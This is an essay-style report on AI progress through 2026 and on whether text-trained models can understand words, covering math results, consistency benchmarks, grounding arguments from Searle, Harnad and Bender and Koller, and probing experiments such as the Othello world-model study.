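The trend was also fairly predictable. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours, and Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the guess was much too low. November's figure was close to the original guess, although the tasks had changed in between.

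The biggest surprise came in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, roughly one in eleven of the 4,000 or so it had put to the model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of these are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. The average result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computation. Almost all came from one AI agent working from one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

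On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who had predicted such progress. Todd notes that Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

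### Where progress has been uneven

The systems that prove such theorems can still miscount the mugs in a photograph. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, in 136 families of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times. The strictest score estimates the chance that a model answers every question in a family correctly four times in a row. A model that gets 23 of its 24 answers in a family right scores only one third for that family.

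The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the strict measure, while Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91.2% to 63.0%. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. But they kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so the exam doesn't show how common such errors are in ordinary use.

The study by Kelly and colleagues doesn't show that people are more consistent either. Four people tried the original question in each family, and 90.8% of their answers were correct, a lower share than for the best models. A person who made random mistakes at that rate would get sixteen questions in a row right only about 21% of the time. This comparison suggests that we expect more consistency from a machine than from a colleague, though the study did not test people this way and real mistakes aren't random.

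The models had most trouble with looking at pictures, whereas people had most trouble with logic and arithmetic. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the models' wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions or directions and wrong counts. More test-time computation hardly helped with visual questions. Going from low to high effort raised Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score on them by 3 points, compared with 42 points on mathematical and symbolic questions. Marcus's 2022 complaint about red and blue cubes concerned the same sort of ability, though in drawing pictures, not reading them.

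AI models' judgement also lags. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit Ord's view that reward training works best where a computer can check the result.

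Real work inside AI companies seems harder for AI than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses OpenAI's own data to estimate that the company's agents could complete research tasks about 12 minutes long 80% of the time. Naam compares this with 26.7 hours, a figure extrapolated from METR's trend, and says the charts overstate AI's abilities 133-fold. Much of that ratio may come from the extrapolation, since METR's own measurements reach 27 hours only at 50% success. Some of the internal tasks may also have been impossible for anyone.

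The OpenAI data look less bleak when less reliability is required. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents finished without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models. If both estimates are about right, success falls slowly as tasks get longer, but even short tasks often go wrong.

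### Dishes and learner drivers

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta to build systems that learn how the physical world behaves, has long pointed out that a ten-year-old can clear the table and load the dishwasher the first time someone asks, and that a seventeen-year-old learns to drive in about twenty hours of practice. No robot does these chores in an unfamiliar home. Driverless taxis do carry passengers in some cities, but training them took far more than twenty hours of driving.

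The dishwasher example tests what machines can do, and the learner driver example tests how much practice they need. A defender of scale can answer that the internet is full of text but has few recordings of what hands feel as they stack plates, so robots lack data rather than a new idea. That answer is reasonable, but it concedes that more text alone would not be enough. The learner driver has also had seventeen years of watching things move, so the twenty hours of practice leave out most of the relevant experience.

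### Hassabis and the Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, is harder to place on either side. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* reports that he now expects AGI in two to three years, when he used to say five to ten. Yet he named two gaps in today's models in a conversation at MIT shown on 3 December 2026, which Huxiu's *诺奖得主哈萨比斯最新访谈* (2026) transcribes. He said they are inconsistent and slip on basic questions, and they can't come up with a truly original conjecture. His example of such a conjecture was the Riemann hypothesis, which AI had proved two weeks earlier but which he wanted a system to be capable of posing.

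He had proposed a test for this in February 2026. According to Cheng (2026) in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, developers would give a system only scientific knowledge from before 1901, and it would have to produce, without hints, what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity and the explanation of the photoelectric effect.

The test is appealing because the answers could not be hidden in the training data. But there is far less text from before 1901 than today's models need, so a failure could mean either that the system lacked originality or that it had too little training data. The test is also a strange measure of human-level ability, since almost every physicist alive in 1905 failed it. Hassabis would reply that AGI should cover everything the human brain has shown it can do, which is a stricter standard than matching an educated adult.

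The mathematical results are mixed evidence on originality. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised a trick from his own papers in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The model had applied an existing idea in two new ways. Another of the October results is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to many problems. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. So today's systems can invent methods, but these results don't test whether they can choose which questions are worth asking, because people chose the problems.

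### Was it scale?

Models grew after 2022, but developers also trained them with rewards on long reasoning, gave them tools such as web search and code execution, and added *scaffolding*, software that lets a model keep notes and work through many steps. The 8% score on Humanity's Last Exam came from a model without tools, and the 74.2% score came from one with them. Nobody has published a score for a model of today's size trained only with the methods of 2022, so the scores don't show how much size contributed.

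Indirect evidence suggests that size alone would have achieved much less. On Epoch AI's index, reasoning models have improved more than twice as fast as others. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), ryan_greenblatt observed that several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, together with far more reward training, had brought somewhat faster progress but no very large jumps. That disappointed people who expected a leap, although a scaling law predicts gradual gains.

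Events have not supported the claim that bigger networks trained only to predict text would be enough for a human-level mind, but the broader claim that present methods plus normal research would be enough has done well. The best evidence for the broader claim is Todd's March 2025 prediction that pretraining, reward training, test-time computation and scaffolding would all keep delivering gains through 2028, which has held so far.

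It is harder to say whether reward training was normal research in 2022. Reward training is much older than language models, and OpenAI was already using it early that year to make a model follow instructions. But de Freitas's list of what remained to be done did not include rewarding a model for long chains of correct reasoning, which turned out to matter a great deal. Models trained this way were already on sale by March 2025, so "current AI approaches" in the AAAI survey included them, and their later successes count more clearly against the 76% than against Marcus.

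Marcus could also claim part of the success, as could the 60% in the AAAI survey who expected symbolic methods, since a model that runs code or checks its proof with a computer combines a neural network with explicit symbols. But Marcus expected that researchers would have to design such a combination. Developers mostly gave ordinary software to a trained network, and the network learned when to use it. This looks more like Sutton's general methods than like a mind with logic built in, though the best scores did come from networks that had symbolic tools.

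### What would count as a refutation

Curves of AI progress are poor evidence here. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no scale of AI ability has equal steps of the kind a temperature scale has, so "exponential progress" and "hitting a wall" can describe the same models measured in different ways. Marcus's bet avoids this problem by listing tasks to be done by 2029, so it is a better test than the AAAI question. The proof-checking task already looks close, since 42% of OpenAI's October results came with complete proofs that a computer had checked, while the kitchen task looks furthest away.

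Believers in scale have made fewer dated predictions, but it would count against them if several generations of models used much more computation without improving at what models do badly now, or if the remaining gaps closed only after somebody replaced the transformer or found a quite different way to train. Humanity's First Exam provides a baseline for how well models read pictures, and early signs favour the believers. GPT-6 Astra scored 74% on the strict measure for visual questions, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, scored 90%.

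Sceptics should say now which methods they regard as current, because otherwise they can attribute any success to a new idea. METR's request for new tests of AI would suit both sides as a test of the claim about scale. People judge the answers by whether they would use them, no computer can check them, and models have so far scored zero. If systems built with the methods of 2026 began to produce tests that METR's staff wanted to run, sceptics would lose one of their best examples. If the score were still zero after a hundredfold increase in computation, believers in scale would have to explain why.

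## Understanding: whether words must be tied to the world

Language models can describe cups in great detail, but a model trained only on text has never seen one or drunk from one. Many critics think it therefore can't understand the word "cup", however good its answers are. In *Raising an AI Teenager*, an essay on Chiang's digients, Catherine Stinson reports the view that language models need to interact with the real world to understand anything, and gives the example of learning the word "cup" by drinking from one.

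1. To understand a word is to be connected to what it is about.
2. Only sensing and acting can make that connection.
3. A system trained on text neither senses nor acts.
4. So a system trained on text doesn't understand words.

In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models*, about half of the language-processing researchers surveyed thought that text alone could give a model some real understanding of language.

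People understand many words for things they have never touched. Suppose Ines grew up in a village where everybody drinks from bowls, and she has read about cups in novels but never seen one. She knows that people drink tea from them, that they break when dropped and that one with a hole in the bottom is useless. Most of us would say that she understands the word, though perhaps not completely. Yet she learned everything she knows about cups in particular from text, as a language model does.

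### A room, a dictionary and an octopus

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) attacked the idea that a computer could understand language just by running the right program. He criticized work by Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, a program of this kind could answer no, although that isn't in the story.

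Searle imagines sitting in a locked room, knowing no Chinese. People outside pass in three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching shapes in one batch with shapes in another and handing certain shapes back. Unknown to him, the batches are background information, a story and some questions, and the shapes he hands back are answers. If the rules are good enough, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

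The most common reply is that Searle is only part of a system, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Neither version of the thought experiment settles the matter, because a whole and its parts can differ in what they understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a thought experiment by David Cole in which each of Cole's neurons is conscious but none knows English, although Cole does. Searle would need another reason to think that memorised rules couldn't produce understanding that the man himself lacks.

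Searle's Chinese room is often used to support the grounding argument, but Searle himself did not think that connecting a program to the world would give it understanding. He considered putting the room inside a robot, so that some of the incoming shapes came from a camera and some of the outgoing ones moved the robot's arms. He thought he would still just be matching shapes. In his view, understanding comes from the causal powers of the brain.

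In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, turned the objection into a problem that builders might solve: how the symbols in a machine could have meaning for the machine itself, and not just for the people who read them. Harnad compares this to learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese, so that every entry leads to more entries. Scholars sometimes decipher dead languages in roughly this way, but they already speak another language and know the world that the texts describe. Harnad thinks nobody could learn a first language this way.

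Harnad's solution is to connect some words directly to things and define the rest in terms of them. A child who can recognise horses and stripes can identify a zebra at first sight after being told that it is a horse with stripes. Ines can likewise learn what a cup is from being told that it is a small bowl with a handle, because she has held bowls and handles all her life. A language model can produce the same definition, but it can connect "bowl" and "handle" only to other words.

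Harnad's *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (December 2025) applied this distinction to language models. In *direct grounding*, a learner discovers which things belong to a category by trial and error, using feedback from doing the right or wrong thing with them. In *verbal grounding*, the learner acquires a new category from a description whose words it has already grounded. Research on dictionaries suggests that as few as 1,000 directly grounded words could define all the others.

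Oddly, this means the source of a description doesn't need any grounding. A language model could explain cups to Ines, and she would learn a grounded word that, according to Harnad, the model doesn't have. He calls what language models do "cheating", because they recombine sentences from people who did have the experience. But if 1,000 grounded words are enough, the grounding that models lack is small compared with what text supplies, and a robot might be able to learn it.

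In *Climbing towards NLU*, the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as a relation between expressions and the intentions they can convey, so understanding a sentence means recovering what the speaker wanted to communicate. Those intentions are about something outside language. In their thought experiment, two people are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but over time it learns to predict the replies. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the two people.

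The octopus handles small talk well. When the other person describes a new coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it can only send something vague like "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear attacks, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has no idea what sticks or bears are, so it can't help. Bender and Koller conclude that no amount of text would be enough, and that a sufficiently sensitive test would expose any system trained only on the form of language. They asked GPT-2, a language model from 2019, a similar question about a bear, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

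The prediction about behaviour has held up badly. By 2023 language models were giving plausible answers to questions about coconut catapults, which shows that a system can give useful advice about sticks without ever having held one. It doesn't show that pure text prediction is enough, because the models were trained on far more than two people's messages, and many had further training on human judgements. The octopus still couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects, and neither could a model that takes in only text, whereas Ines could probably pick out a cup.

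Other critics of AI were more interested in skill than in reference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued from 1965 onwards that explicit rules can't capture the key features of human mental life. He emphasised the unspoken background that shapes how people understand things. For a cup, this would include a feel for how far to tip it. The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks built insect-like robots that found their way around by linking sensing closely to movement, without a large store of facts. Both were reacting to programs full of hand-written rules. Neural networks learn without such rules, which removes part of Dreyfus's objection, but a network trained only on text has had no practice at tipping a cup.

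### Can meaning come from other words?

The first premise, that understanding a word requires a connection to what it is about, is most plausible for words like "cup" and "coconut". Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, point out that many meaningful words don't refer to anything a person could point to. People reason about justice, which is abstract, and about perpetual motion machines, which can't exist.

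According to *conceptual role theory*, a concept gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts. Piantadosi and Hill give the example of a postage stamp. We picture a small piece of paper, but a country could make its stamps of glass, or replace them with electronic tags inside the envelope, and we'd still call them stamps if people bought them to get letters delivered. Similarly, a cup could be made of paper, steel or ice, and it would still be a cup because of what people do with it. Ines knows most of the relations between "cup" and other concepts, and a language model may learn many of them from text.

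If this is right, knowing that a model was trained on text isn't enough to tell us whether it grasps a meaning. We'd have to find out how its internal states relate to one another. Piantadosi and Hill think that text can reveal the relations between human concepts because those concepts helped produce the text, much as someone can work out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon.

But relations between words don't always determine what the words refer to. People in a mirror-image copy of our world would write the same books as we do, word for word, but they would call "left" what we call "right". Their books would say that the heart is on the left, as ours do, but their hearts would be on the other side. So nothing in the books settles which side "left" means. Ines can settle it by feeling her own heartbeat. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, make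 the general point that indefinitely many networks of concepts could be coherent, so something outside a network has to connect it to our world.

Piantadosi and Hill can accept most of this. They treat reference as one part of meaning, which matters for some words but not others, and they agree that the octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like. Their position seems the most sensible. The premise is too strong as a rule for every word, since the meaning of "and" may consist entirely of its relations to other words. Those relations supply much, but not all, of the meaning of "cup" and "left".

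Intention raises a separate problem. "Cup" can mean something to drink from, a trophy or a measure of flour. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that the speaker's intentions and other attitudes fix the meaning, and that language models lack the necessary attitudes. Piantadosi and Hill reply that a model's internal states represent aspects of meaning and cause the words it produces, which is one sense of intending them. They also think that large models probably do some implicit planning. But reliably picking the right sense of "cup" from the context doesn't show that a model wants to tell anybody anything.

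### Can text alone connect a word to the world?

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) challenges the idea that thinking requires senses. He defines a *pure thinker* as a being that can think but has never been able to sense anything, or even to form mental images. He imagines one starting with arithmetic and proving that there are infinitely many primes, which doesn't seem to require any senses. Avicenna, an eleventh-century philosopher, proposed a similar thought experiment known as the floating man. A fully formed man comes into existence in mid-air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that he can't feel them, and Avicenna holds that he would still know that he exists.

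Chalmers argues that since we can conceive of a mind without senses, it is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. He considers several possible reasons, such as the theory that all concepts are partly made of sensory experience. The evidence supports this theory for some human concepts, like "red", but not for all of them. He also accepts that a human born without any senses would very probably never learn to think. So the argument shows at most that such a mind could exist, and leaves open whether any practical kind of training would produce one.

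A language model receives text, so Chalmers adds a *pure thinker/talker*, which can also understand and produce language but has no other senses. After reading enough about Barack Obama, it could think about him, as people do about politicians they know only from newspapers. It couldn't fully grasp "red", though. Chalmers compares it to Mary, who in a well-known thought experiment knows all the physical facts about colour but has always lived in a black-and-white room. "Cup" falls in between. A pure thinker/talker could know what cups are for and how their shape helps, but it would know about warm china only from descriptions, whereas a person who has never felt warm china may have felt a warm bowl.

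Text could connect a model's words to real cups in the way that other people connect our words to things we have never encountered. Coelho Mollo and Millière use the example of enriched uranium. Most people have never been near any, but they can still refer to it because the word reached them through a chain of people that leads back to the substance. Text forms part of such chains. This also solves the problem of "left" in one sense, because a model trained on our books gets the word from people who used it for our left. It could then refer to the left without being able to point to it.

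A chain isn't enough, however, because anything that represents the world must be able to misrepresent it. Smoke carries information about fire but can't misrepresent it. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore add a second condition, taken from theories of how brain states come to be about things. Evolution or learning must have given an internal state the job of carrying the information. For example, certain cells in the visual part of the brain have the job of detecting edges, so firing when there is no edge is an error.

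They argue that training by human feedback can give a language model's states such a job. People rank the model's answers partly by whether they are true, and training strengthens whatever helps produce the answers people prefer. If a trained model outputs that cups have no bottom, it has failed to describe cups correctly, which is something it is supposed to do. Training only to predict the next word might occasionally be enough too, in a narrow domain like a board game, where a model predicts moves best if it keeps track of the board.

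Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that this stretches the theory too far. The theory worked well for animals such as frogs. A frog that snaps at shadows instead of flies goes hungry, so the flies themselves shape what its detector does. A language model's training depends on people who judge sentences, and Cojocariu says the model borrows its connection to the world from them. Part of this is clearly right, because if all the raters believed the same falsehood about cups, training would reward it.

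But borrowing alone is not a sufficient objection, because Ines borrows from novelists and people borrow from chemists when they talk about uranium. The model differs in that *all* its connections to the world are borrowed. In a later summary of their argument, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that this is a substantial difference from the biological case. Some training avoids this problem. When a computer checks whether a program runs, the model learns from the result itself rather than from a rater's opinion.

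Coelho Mollo and Millière also don't claim that language models understand anything. Brain cells that represent edges don't understand edges, and the same might be true of a model's states. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what we gain by showing that a model refers to things if this isn't evidence of understanding. The gain is small, but it removes one reason for saying that the model can't understand. Anyone who still thinks so would have to explain what else is missing.

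### Models with cameras and robots with arms

The leading models are no longer trained on text alone. They also take in images and have had a good deal of training by reward. Bender and Koller's conclusion did not cover such systems. They wrote that a model could conceivably learn meaning from data that supplemented the text, to the extent that those data represented what speakers intended.

Bender and Koller imagined a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on a large website, but never on what the programs did when they ran, and argued that it could not learn what the code means. They granted that a learner would have partial grounding if it could recognise and interpret the tests people write for their programs, which pair inputs with correct outputs. Developers now train models by running the programs the models write and rewarding the ones that work. By Bender and Koller's standard,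 such a model could have learned what a good deal of code means, even if it has not learned what words like "cup" refer to.

Coelho Mollo and Millière use a thought experiment to argue that a camera would not do for "cup" what running programs does for code. In it, millions of people receive a brain implant at birth that records everything they ever see, hear, feel and do. Engineers train a network on the recordings to predict the next few seconds. The network would connect "cup" with how a cup looks, how heavy it feels and the movement of lifting it. But it would have learned all this from recordings of other people's lives, as a language model learns from their writing. It could therefore connect the word to an image without connecting either of them to an actual cup.

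They apply the same reasoning to CLIP, a real system that learns to match pictures with captions. They think CLIP probably doesn't refer to things in the world, because nothing in its training gives it the job of being right about them. This is hard to accept because captions are usually true of their pictures, so learning to match them looks a lot like learning to be right about what was photographed. If human ratings of text can connect a chatbot to cups, it is unclear why millions of captioned photographs couldn't do the same for CLIP.

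Their argument about robots is more convincing. In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction such as "bring me an apple" into steps, and other software moves the robot. The language model wasn't trained on whether the apple arrived, so attaching it to a body didn't connect its words to apples any better. In their later summary, Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast this with newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose developers train one model on images, language, and the robot's posture and movements together. Some of that model's internal states persist because they help the robot succeed. A robot trained this way on cups would have a connection to them without anyone having to put it into words.

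So a body isn't enough to ground a system's words, but Harnad thinks it is necessary. He argues that acting matters as much as sensing, and that grounding requires a robot that can do whatever a person can do with things. Taken literally, this is too strict, because a two-year-old can do far less than an adult but may well know what a cup is. Also, in Harnad's own theory, people learn their first categories one at a time, and a robot could plausibly do the same.

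His account of learning supports a weaker requirement, that a learner can act on the things a word is about and find out when it has made a mistake. Whether that takes a body depends on the word. An AI agent that opens, changes and deletes files gets this kind of correction for "file" without a body. For "cup" it would need a robot arm, or perhaps a good simulation. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a 2020 experiment in which an agent in a virtual room looked at an unfamiliar object, received a text such as "This is a dax", and then had to pick up a dax when told to. They have little doubt that its words referred to the virtual objects. Chen and colleagues' alien, who talks to us only by radio, doesn't count against this requirement, since it presumably grew up dealing with things on its own planet.

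The scale claim depends heavily on which requirement is correct. If models need to act and be corrected, more text won't be enough, but developers can add robot data and practical tasks to the training they already do. This would be expensive and slow, though it might not need a fundamentally new idea. If Searle is right, the added training wouldn't produce understanding. A robot could wash the cups, put them away and set aside the one with a crack, and he would still say that it didn't understand what a cup was.

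## What experiments show that text alone does and does not teach

Experiments can show how much of the world's structure a language model learns without senses, though they can't settle whether it understands the word "cup". Some researchers ask models the same questions that psychologists ask people, and others look for structure in the numbers inside the network.

### Rating four thousand words

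Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared how language models and people rated 4,442 English words. The human ratings came from two earlier psychology studies, one with 829 people and the other with 3,500, and covered 18 features. Seven of these features, such as how pleasant a word is or how large a thing it refers to, have no direct link to the senses or movement. Six concern the senses, including sensations inside the body, and five concern movement, such as how much people experience "flower" through actions of the hand and arm.

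Xu and colleagues gave the same instructions to four models. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also trained on images. The models kept answering that they had no body, so the team asked how much "human beings" experience each word.

People disagree about such ratings, so a fair standard for a model is how much people agree with one another. In the table, a model passes on a feature if there was no sign that it agreed with individual people less than they agree with one another.

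| Kind of feature | Passes by all four models | Passes by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sensory nor motor | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

Only GPT-4 passed any of the tests on the senses or movement. Its ratings matched people's average ratings better on pleasantness (a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match) than on touch (0.76) or on the hand and arm (0.66). Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the weakness on movement. People may seldom write about how they move, or this kind of knowledge may depend more on having a body. More text about movement would help only if the first explanation is right.

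Training on images seemed to help most with features related to vision. The more closely a feature was linked to vision in people's ratings, the more GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, and this relationship accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains. For Gemini and PaLM, the figure was only 26%. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides its training on images. Taste has almost nothing to do with vision in people's ratings, yet GPT-3.5 fell 2.79 standard deviations short of human agreement on taste and GPT-4 only 0.05. It is hard to see how images could have caused that improvement. Xu and colleagues also mention that DeepSeek-V3, a later model trained on text, did about as well as GPT-4. So much of the apparent effect of images may come from better training in general.

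Later studies suggest that the gap comes partly from the training data. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes work by Wu and colleagues in which models performed substantially better after training on some of the human ratings. The models improved without having bodies, although the ratings came from people who have them. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) tested 21 models by asking them to list properties of abstract concepts, and their lists differed widely from people's. But the study also found signs of features related to the senses, inner states and social life inside two of Google's Gemma 3 models, so models may represent more of these things than their lists show.

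### Colour without sight

Colour is a good case for comparing models with people, because someone born blind has to learn about it almost entirely from what others say. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues found that blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to say that a banana is yellow or a stop sign is red. But both groups reasoned about colour in much the same way. They expected two bananas or two stop signs to be the same colour, but not two cars, since a car's colour is unrelated to its function. They also made similar inferences about invented objects.

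The blind participants had evidently learned a theory of colour from language, even where they had not learned all the facts. A language model does well on the facts because its training text mentions yellow bananas many times. But the comparison supports the case for text only up to a point, because people born blind lack only sight and still handle bananas and ride in cars, while a text model has no senses at all.

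Text also carries some information about which colours look alike. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, placed 18 common colour words in a three-dimensional colour space, where distance reflects how different two colours look. The positions came from an earlier study in which 51 people named 330 colour samples. They then ran the words through BERT, an early language model, in hundreds of simple sentences such as "the skirt is red", and recorded the *vector*, or list of numbers, the network used to represent each word.

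A simple linear formula could turn these vectors into positions in the colour space. To check that the fit was not just memorisation, Abdou and colleagues repeated the exercise with the colours shuffled. At best, the formula explained 76 percentage points more of the variation for the real colours than for the shuffled ones. Simply counting which words occur near each colour word achieved 70 to 72 points, so most of the layout could be recovered from word counts, and BERT added a little. The match was also rough. On a stricter test, which compared how the vectors and the colour space ranked all pairs of colours by similarity, BERT scored 0.24 with the same plain sentences, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

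An experiment with directions gave a similar result. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a 2022 study by Patel and Pavlick, who drew small grids out of text characters and showed language models a few examples of words such as "left" or "north". GPT-3 could then apply related direction words that weren't in the examples, even in a rotated grid, while smaller models could not. It had apparently learned from text how directions relate to each other, and needed the examples to connect them to the grid. We would expect this if books can't settle which side "left" means, as the mirror-image world suggested.

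Text also contains information about where places are. *Language, Environment, and Robotic Navigation* (2024) reports that an early method based on which words occur together reproduced a map of American cities. Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh found in 2012 that the words that occur together in *The Lord of the Rings* encode the layout of Middle-earth. Middle-earth is fictional, so a map recovered from text shows the place the text describes, whether or not it exists.

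### What a probe can show

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for information about places and dates inside Llama 2, a family of language models. They used *probes*, which are small models that researchers train separately to predict a fact, such as a city's latitude, from the numbers inside a network as it processes the city's name. If the probe also works for cities it was not trained on, the network's numbers must contain information about latitude in some form.

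A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds, and a powerful probe may have computed part of the answer itself. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that deals with both problems. They trained a small network on transcripts of Othello, a board game in which each move places a disc and flips the opposing discs it encloses. The transcripts contained only lists of moves such as "A4", with no board or rules. A square can change colour many times in a game, so the list doesn't show the position directly.

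After training on 20 million random legal games, the network's first choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorization can't explain this, because when Li and colleagues trained another network on games that excluded one of the four possible opening moves, its error rate on the full range of games was still just 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. On the seventh of the network's eight layers, the probe was wrong 1.7% of the time. The same kind of probe was wrong 26.2% of the time on an untrained network, so the probe alone couldn't explain the low error rate. To test whether the network used this internal representation of the board, they altered the network's internal values until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. The network's predicted moves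 changed to fit the altered board.

In this experiment, a *linear* probe, which can only add up the network's internal numbers with fixed weights, was wrong at least 20% of the time. Li and colleagues concluded that the network had no simple linear representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found one. Linear probes worked well when they were trained to detect whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black or white. So when a probe finds nothing, the researcher may have tested for the wrong property.

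The Othello experiment shows that learning to predict symbols can force a network to build a model of the situation they describe. Othello is an unusually favourable case because the moves completely determine the board, whereas no description of a kitchen determines where everything in it is. Even in Othello the training data mattered. When a network was trained on championship games, the best probe for reading the board from its internal state was wrong 9.4% of the time, though this network also had fewer than a hundredth as many games to learn from.

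### Good routes from a bad map

Keyon Vafa and colleagues showed in 2024 that a network can predict well without an accurate model of what it is predicting. They trained one on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York, and it produced valid routes almost every time. When they closed 1% of the streets, forcing detours, its success rate dropped to 67%. The map implied by its routes contained streets that do not exist. Huxiu cites this as a typical failure of language models.

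In a 2025 study, researchers trained a network on simulated orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to give the force acting on each planet. This should have been easy if the network had been using Newton's law of gravity, but the forces it gave fitted a strange formula instead, and the formula was different for each sample of solar systems.

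Kepler predicted where planets would be without knowing about gravity. The network also succeeded at its task, but its accurate predictions did not show that it had learned the law of gravity. Similarly, a language model can recite Newton's law because it has read it, which does not show that it understands the law. The taxi result is perhaps more worrying in practice, because people rely on a model of the world most when something unexpected happens.

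These networks show that a low prediction error is weak evidence of a correct world model, which is a problem for the argument that enough text prediction will force a network to learn what produces the data. They were small and trained on a single kind of data, so larger models may not fail in the same way. The Othello network did learn the board. Whether a network learns the true structure seems to depend on whether a simpler substitute would predict the training data just as well.

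### Do different models arrive at the same picture?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks trained on text and networks trained on images represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow. The name comes from Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of real things. On this hypothesis, text and images are both shadows of the same world, and models are recovering the structure of that world. One reason Huh and colleagues give is that few representations work well for many tasks at once, so fewer are available to models that can do more.

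To test this, they took pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision model turned each picture into a vector, and a language model did the same for each caption. For each picture, they found the ten pictures that the vision model placed nearest to it, and for its caption, the ten captions that the language model placed nearest. The score is the average share of items that appear in both lists:

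$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_{\text{image}}(i)\cap N_{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of picture–caption pairs, $k$ is ten, and each $N(i)$ is the set of nearest neighbours of item $i$. Better language models matched vision models more closely, although neither kind was trained on the other's data. The highest score was about 0.16, which means the two sets shared about 1.6 of their ten neighbours on average. Huh and colleagues left open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement. They also granted that some things can't be conveyed in every medium, such as the experience of a total eclipse or the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech".

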